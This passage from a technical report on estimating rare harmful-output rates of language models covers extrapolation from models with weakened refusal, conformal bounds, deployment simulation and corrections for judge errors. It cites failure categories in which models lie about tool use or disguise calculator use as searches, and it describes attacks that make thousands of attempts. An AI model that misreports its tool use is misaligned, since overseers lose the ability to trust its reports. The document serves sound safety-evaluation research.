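Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the original model. The method lowers $\alpha$ from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until at least half of the outputs are harmful. It then raises $\alpha$ towards 1, with up to 100 runs at each setting, and stops when a setting produces no harmful outputs. On the prompts tested, the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly a straight line in $\alpha$ wherever the rate was below 50%. The method extends this line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the original model's failure rate.

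Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench prompts for which the original model produced no harmful answers in 100 runs. Some of these prompts produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. They measured how often the method ranked a prompt that did so above one that did not. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to rank the prompts as accurately.

That figure measures how well the method sorts prompts by risk but, like the rankings from adaptive tests, doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. Stopping when no run fails also tends to make the estimates too high. At a setting where the true rate is 0.5%, 100 runs contain no failures 61% of the time. When there are failures, the observed rate averages 1.3%, which flattens the line. The method beat importance sampling in the same test, but Pernice and Aranguri drew the importance samples directly from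 the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

For the forecast to hold, the line has to stay straight between the last setting with visible failures and the original model, a range in which the evaluator has no failures to fit. A second kind of failure can bend the line there. Suppose weakened refusal causes harmful answers in 50% of outputs at $\alpha=0.5$, and this rate falls tenfold with each increase of 0.1, reaching 5 in a million at $\alpha=1$. Suppose the model also misreads the request and produces something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, regardless of $\alpha$. With 100 runs at each of the settings 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the evaluator has a 3% chance of seeing even one failure of the second kind. The forecast for $\alpha=1$ would be about 5 in a million, but the true rate is 105 in a million, 21 times as high.

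Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to a whole evaluation instead of a single prompt. An evaluator with a condition grid could draw conditions at random for each mixed model and extrapolate the average rate across the grid. That average would include many more kinds of failure, each with its own slope, so the line would be more likely to bend.

### How many outputs before the first failure?

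In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many outputs a model can produce for a prompt before one is unsafe. For example, if the outputs are independent, a prompt with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of failing within 105 outputs.

The method trains a model to predict, for each prompt, a number of outputs that should usually all be safe. This prediction may be badly wrong, so Davidov and colleagues correct it with conformal prediction. They run the tested model on a separate set of calibration prompts and lower the predicted numbers until at most about 10% of these prompts produce an unsafe output before the predicted number is reached. To save runs, they test only a random selection of the calibration prompts and correct for this with inverse-probability weights. They have to set the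 maximum number of runs for each prompt before seeing any of its outputs.

The resulting bound is guaranteed to hold however poor the predictor is, even if a prompt's outputs depend on one another, as when an attacker keeps revising an attempt. But the guarantee requires the calibration prompts and later prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution, and we can't tell from a calibration set whether future users will write similar prompts.

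With a finite calibration set, the guaranteed coverage is somewhat below 90%. For 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence in the calibration, Davidov and colleagues' formula guarantees coverage of at least 87% if no weight exceeds 1, but only 72% if weights can reach 10. Actual coverage can be higher. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with about 30 million completions of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, using an automatic classifier to detect toxicity. Coverage was close to 90% at every budget they tried.

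This coverage is an average over prompts, so it protects only weakly against a few bad conditions. In the constructed grid, predicting at least 95,000 safe outputs for every condition would be right about 90% of the time. The prediction would be wrong nearly every time for the 240 worst conditions, which typically produce a failure within ten outputs, but these conditions are too few to affect the average much. For the same reason, Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% coverage holds for that group.

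### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The forecasts so far assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. A developer with a model already in use can make its tests more realistic by reusing real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. A judge then counts failures in 20 categories, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After the release, the same judge counts failures in real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the outcome.

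*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) uses plain Monte Carlo on past requests, so its method extrapolates to a new release but not to rarer failures. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as large. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

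| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test on prompts that had caused trouble before. It was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did better in 11 of the 20 categories than assuming no change, but its average score was slightly worse than that assumption's.

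Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They revised the simulation after the release but before looking at the observed rates, and later corrected two errors in the comparison data, so the final analysis isn't a fully blind test.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 in 100,000. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from the previous model, the forecast corresponds to about three failures, and an exact 95% interval would end at about 4.4 in 100,000. That interval accounts only for random sampling from the simulation, not for any difference between the simulation and real use.

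To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulated environment, including how its tools behaved, not from changes in what users asked. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The company has since worked on simulating tools more realistically. In a test on coding agents, another model imitated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A model judge could hardly tell the simulated trajectories from real ones.

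An evaluator can measure this kind of error on the old model before a release, but can't check in advance how people will use the new one. People may use a new ability to make requests that the old conversations don't contain, and more replays wouldn't add them. The method also can't measure a failure that doesn't appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and notes that replaying one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

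## What do the judge's errors do to a rare rate?

Every calculation on the constructed grid has so far assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Real judges miss some failures and flag some harmless runs. A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless runs that it flags. (Many papers report specificity instead, which is $1-f$.) If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

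$$r=sp+f(1-p)$$

of all runs. The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. The constructed grid's true average failure rate is 1.1 in 10,000, but the judge's flags give a rate of 1.1 in 1,000, ten times too high. In 50,000 runs it flags about 55, of which 50 are false alarms and 5 are real, so only 9% of its flags are correct. In a validation test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, 99.9% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

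An exact interval doesn't correct for the judge's errors, because it is an interval for $r$, the rate at which the judge flags runs. With 55 flags, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 83 to 143 in 100,000, which excludes the true failure rate of 11 in 100,000. More runs would narrow the interval around $r$ without bringing it closer to the true failure rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is $p=f/(1-s+f)$, which is about 1% for this judge.

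A judge's false-positive rate varies widely with the kind of output. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. They found 43 false positives among 314 harmless outputs (14%), and 3 missed failures. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. Plain refusals are easier to judge, which may be why false positives seem to have been much rarer on Olmo's answers in the repeated-sampling experiment.

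### Subtracting the false alarms

Solving the equation above for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat r-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}.$$

For a rare failure, this correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. On the grid, 110 flags per 100,000 runs minus 100 false alarms leaves 10, and dividing by 0.899 gives 11. A small error in either number is large compared with the difference.

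Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the error rates are themselves estimates. If people have verified $m_0$ harmless outputs and $m_1$ failures, and the judge has given a verdict on each, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

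The last term is tiny when $p$ is small, so 100 verified failures are plenty. The middle term takes many more verified examples to shrink. The table shows its effect on the constructed grid with 50,000 runs.

| Verified harmless outputs | Standard error from the false-positive rate, per 100,000 | Total standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111 | 112 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 20 |
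| 1 million | 3.5 | 17 |
| 10 million | 1.1 | 17 |

Reducing the error from this source to the size of the true rate takes about 100,000 verified outputs, twice the number of runs in the evaluation. Reducing it to a tenth of the true rate takes about 10 million. Even then, the total error stays at 17 in 100,000, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from one evaluation to the next. With a perfect judge, the total error would be under 5 in 100,000.

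Leaving out the uncertainty in the false-positive rate can make the interval badly wrong. With 1,000 verified harmless outputs, the judge has a 37% chance of flagging none. The estimated false-positive rate is then zero, so the correction subtracts nothing and the estimate is about 11 times too high. The middle term of the variance is also zero, so the interval is narrow and excludes the true rate. The formula's nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 63% of the time.

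Resampling has the same weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws both error rates in each bootstrap round, which is right in principle, but a false-positive rate of zero would be redrawn as zero every time. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one invented correct verdict and one invented error to each group of verified outputs. On the grid, a calibration set without false positives would then give an interval from 0 to about 2.3 in 1,000, which contains the true rate but extends to about 20 times that rate.

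If the judge flags two or more of the 1,000 harmless outputs, which happens 26% of the time, the corrected rate is usually negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates in one dataset fell below zero, and one of the error rates used there rested on only three human labels. Edwards and colleagues correct the 5.3% positive rate in an HIV survey to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 verified negatives.

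### Error rates from another model

Reusing one set of judge error rates for many models reduces labelling, but it can give wrong comparisons because the judge's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions, with Mistral Large judging whether answers were correct. The judge's $s-f$, which is Youden's J applied to the judge, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's error rates for the other reversed the sign of the estimated difference in accuracy, and the interval excluded the true difference.

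Much smaller discrepancies matter when failures are rare. If the judge's false-positive rate on the new model's outputs is 1.1 in 1,000 and the evaluator subtracts 1.0 in 1,000, the estimate on the constructed grid doubles. If the rate is 0.9 in 1,000, the same subtraction reduces the estimate to about zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of the judges it examined changed with the attack, the model attacked and the topic, which gives reason to expect larger shifts than these in adversarial tests.

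### Checking every flagged run

A person can measure the false-positive rate with less work by reading only the flagged runs and counting the false alarms, because nearly all unflagged runs are harmless when failures are rare. But someone who does this for the evaluation's own runs no longer needs the false-positive rate, because they can discard the false alarms.

On the constructed grid, this means reading about 55 outputs. About 5 are real failures, and dividing by 50,000 gives 10 in 100,000, which is 90% of the true rate. The relative standard error is 45%, compared with 43% for a perfect judge and 150% for the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates known exactly. Reading 55 outputs therefore gives a more precise estimate than verifying 10 million.

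It also allows the evaluator to use a more sensitive judge. If a lower threshold raised the sensitivity to 99% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the evaluator would have about 500 flagged runs to read, which would take a few days. The judge would miss a tenth as many failures.

The person who reads the flagged outputs has to be accurate too. A reader who wrongly confirms 5% of the 50 false alarms would add 2.5 spurious failures to the 5 real ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it. Knowing that every output was flagged gives readers a similar hint, so it is better to mix in some unflagged ones.

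### The failures that the judge misses

Checking the flagged outputs doesn't find the failures the judge missed. The confirmed failures can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, because the judge caught all of them. Estimating it from the evaluation's own runs means having a person look for failures among the unflagged ones. This is the original rare-event problem with a lower rate, about one failure in every 91,000 unflagged runs in the constructed grid. Someone who read all 49,945 unflagged outputs would find no missed failure 58% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 with no failures would show only that missed failures make up less than 0.3% of unflagged runs.

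In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Nearly all of these attempts fail, so people labeled only the outputs that an automatic judge had flagged. The corrected success rates remove false alarms but can't include successful attacks that the judge missed.

The usual alternative is to test the judge on known failures from elsewhere. If it catches 90 of 100, an exact lower limit on its sensitivity is 82%. Five confirmed failures in 50,000 runs give an upper limit of 23 in 100,000 for failures that the judge catches, and dividing by 0.82 gives 28 in 100,000 for all failures. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result has at most a 5% chance. This upper limit is valid if the judge is as likely to catch the failures in these runs as the known ones. That is a strong assumption, because known failures tend to be kinds that somebody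 has already learned to recognise.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality gate with a measured sensitivity of zero. In 100 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. The Rogan-Gladen formula then becomes zero divided by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the evaluating language model's comments included a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of those comments counted. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, including whatever turns the judge's comments into a count.

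The judge also missed particular kinds of defects. It can spot a made-up statistic in a single reply, but it has to compare several turns to notice that the agent has confirmed the wrong order. A sensitivity of 90% could mean that the judge catches 90% of every kind of failure, or that it catches all failures of the common kinds and none of another kind.

### Repeated verdicts, and comparisons instead of rates

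A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same text. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that repeats the judgement more often for outputs whose scores vary most. The method needed about half as many judgements as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error in the average scores. It assumes that the judge's errors on each output average out to zero.

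For rare failures, it matters a lot whether the judge's errors are independent between readings. If each reading of a harmless output has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a majority vote of three readings lowers the false-positive rate to about 3 in a million, which leaves almost no false alarms in the grid. If the judge instead flags the same 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs every time, voting doesn't lower the rate at all. The false alarms in *SARSteer* all followed one pattern, so they look more like the second case.

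Evaluators can also give up on absolute rates and compare models. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the false alarms cancel on average:

$$r_1-r_2=(s-f)(p_1-p_2).$$

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, take this approach for safety tests without human labels. They checked that their scores separated ordinary models from versions with refusal removed, and that the tested model explained more of the variation in scores than the judge or the model playing the user. The choice of judge still mattered, with a partial $\eta^2$ (a measure of explained variance) of 0.25, compared with 0.52 for the tested model. Their results therefore support claims about which model is safer under a fixed set-up, but not about the absolute level of safety.

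They also measured how often smaller judges gave a low or passing severity rating to something that a GPT-5 judge had rated critical or high. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so 44% of the time, and two larger ones did so about 10% of the time. These rates measure disagreement with the stronger GPT-5 judge, so they leave out failures that both judges miss.

False alarms still add noise after their bias has been cancelled. Suppose a second model fails at a rate of 22 in 100,000 on the constructed grid, twice the first model's rate. If the example judge scores 50,000 runs of each model, the expected difference between them is less than half its standard error.

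*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for estimating the judge's habits and the models' quality together. The framework fits a regression to scores from people and automatic graders, with one term for the grader, one for the model graded and one for each pairing of the two. The pairing terms can reveal a grader that favours certain models, which is the problem Fiedler found with shared error rates. All the paper's examples use simulated data, mostly scores from 1 to 10, and none involves a rare failure.

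For yes-or-no verdicts, a regression of this kind usually assumes that the grader multiplies the odds of a flag by a constant. But the example judge's multiplier falls as the true rate rises, from 10 at 1.1 in 10,000 to 1 at 1% and 0.9 at 10%. A grader effect learned from common failures would therefore account for almost none of the false alarms in a rare-failure test.

### Judging the outputs of a substitute model

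With importance sampling, the judge scores outputs from the proposal instead of the tested model. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, the weighted average converges to the rate at which it would flag the tested model's outputs. That rate includes false alarms, so if the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of those outputs, the estimate converges to about 1 in 1,000 or more, even if real failures are much rarer.

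A typical batch won't show this floor. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the proposal fails half the time. Of 500 samples, about 250 are failures with a weight of 2 in a million each, and the other 250 are harmless outputs with a weight of about 2 each. With the example judge, 78% of batches contain no false alarm, and the estimate is about 0.9 in a million. In the other 22%, each false alarm adds 2/500, or 0.4%, which is 4,000 times the true rate. Reading the flagged outputs from highest weight to lowest would catch such an error quickly.

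The judge's sensitivity may also differ between the two models. Angell and colleagues give an example of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B that starts with a warning that fake passports are illegal, then describes how to make one. A less safe model might skip the warning, which would make its failures easier to detect. If the judge caught 99% of the proposal's failures but only 60% of the tested model's, an evaluator who measured sensitivity on the proposal would correct for almost none of the missed failures. Weighting the labelled outputs would fix this in principle, but a few of them could then largely determine the estimated sensitivity.

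Angell and colleagues list the judge's errors among their method's limitations. Their comparison with ordinary sampling can't measure those errors, because the same judge produced both sets of figures. Yang and colleagues used token events, which need no judge, so their accuracy figures for those events don't include judge error. An evaluator measuring harmful answers would have to add judge error to those figures.
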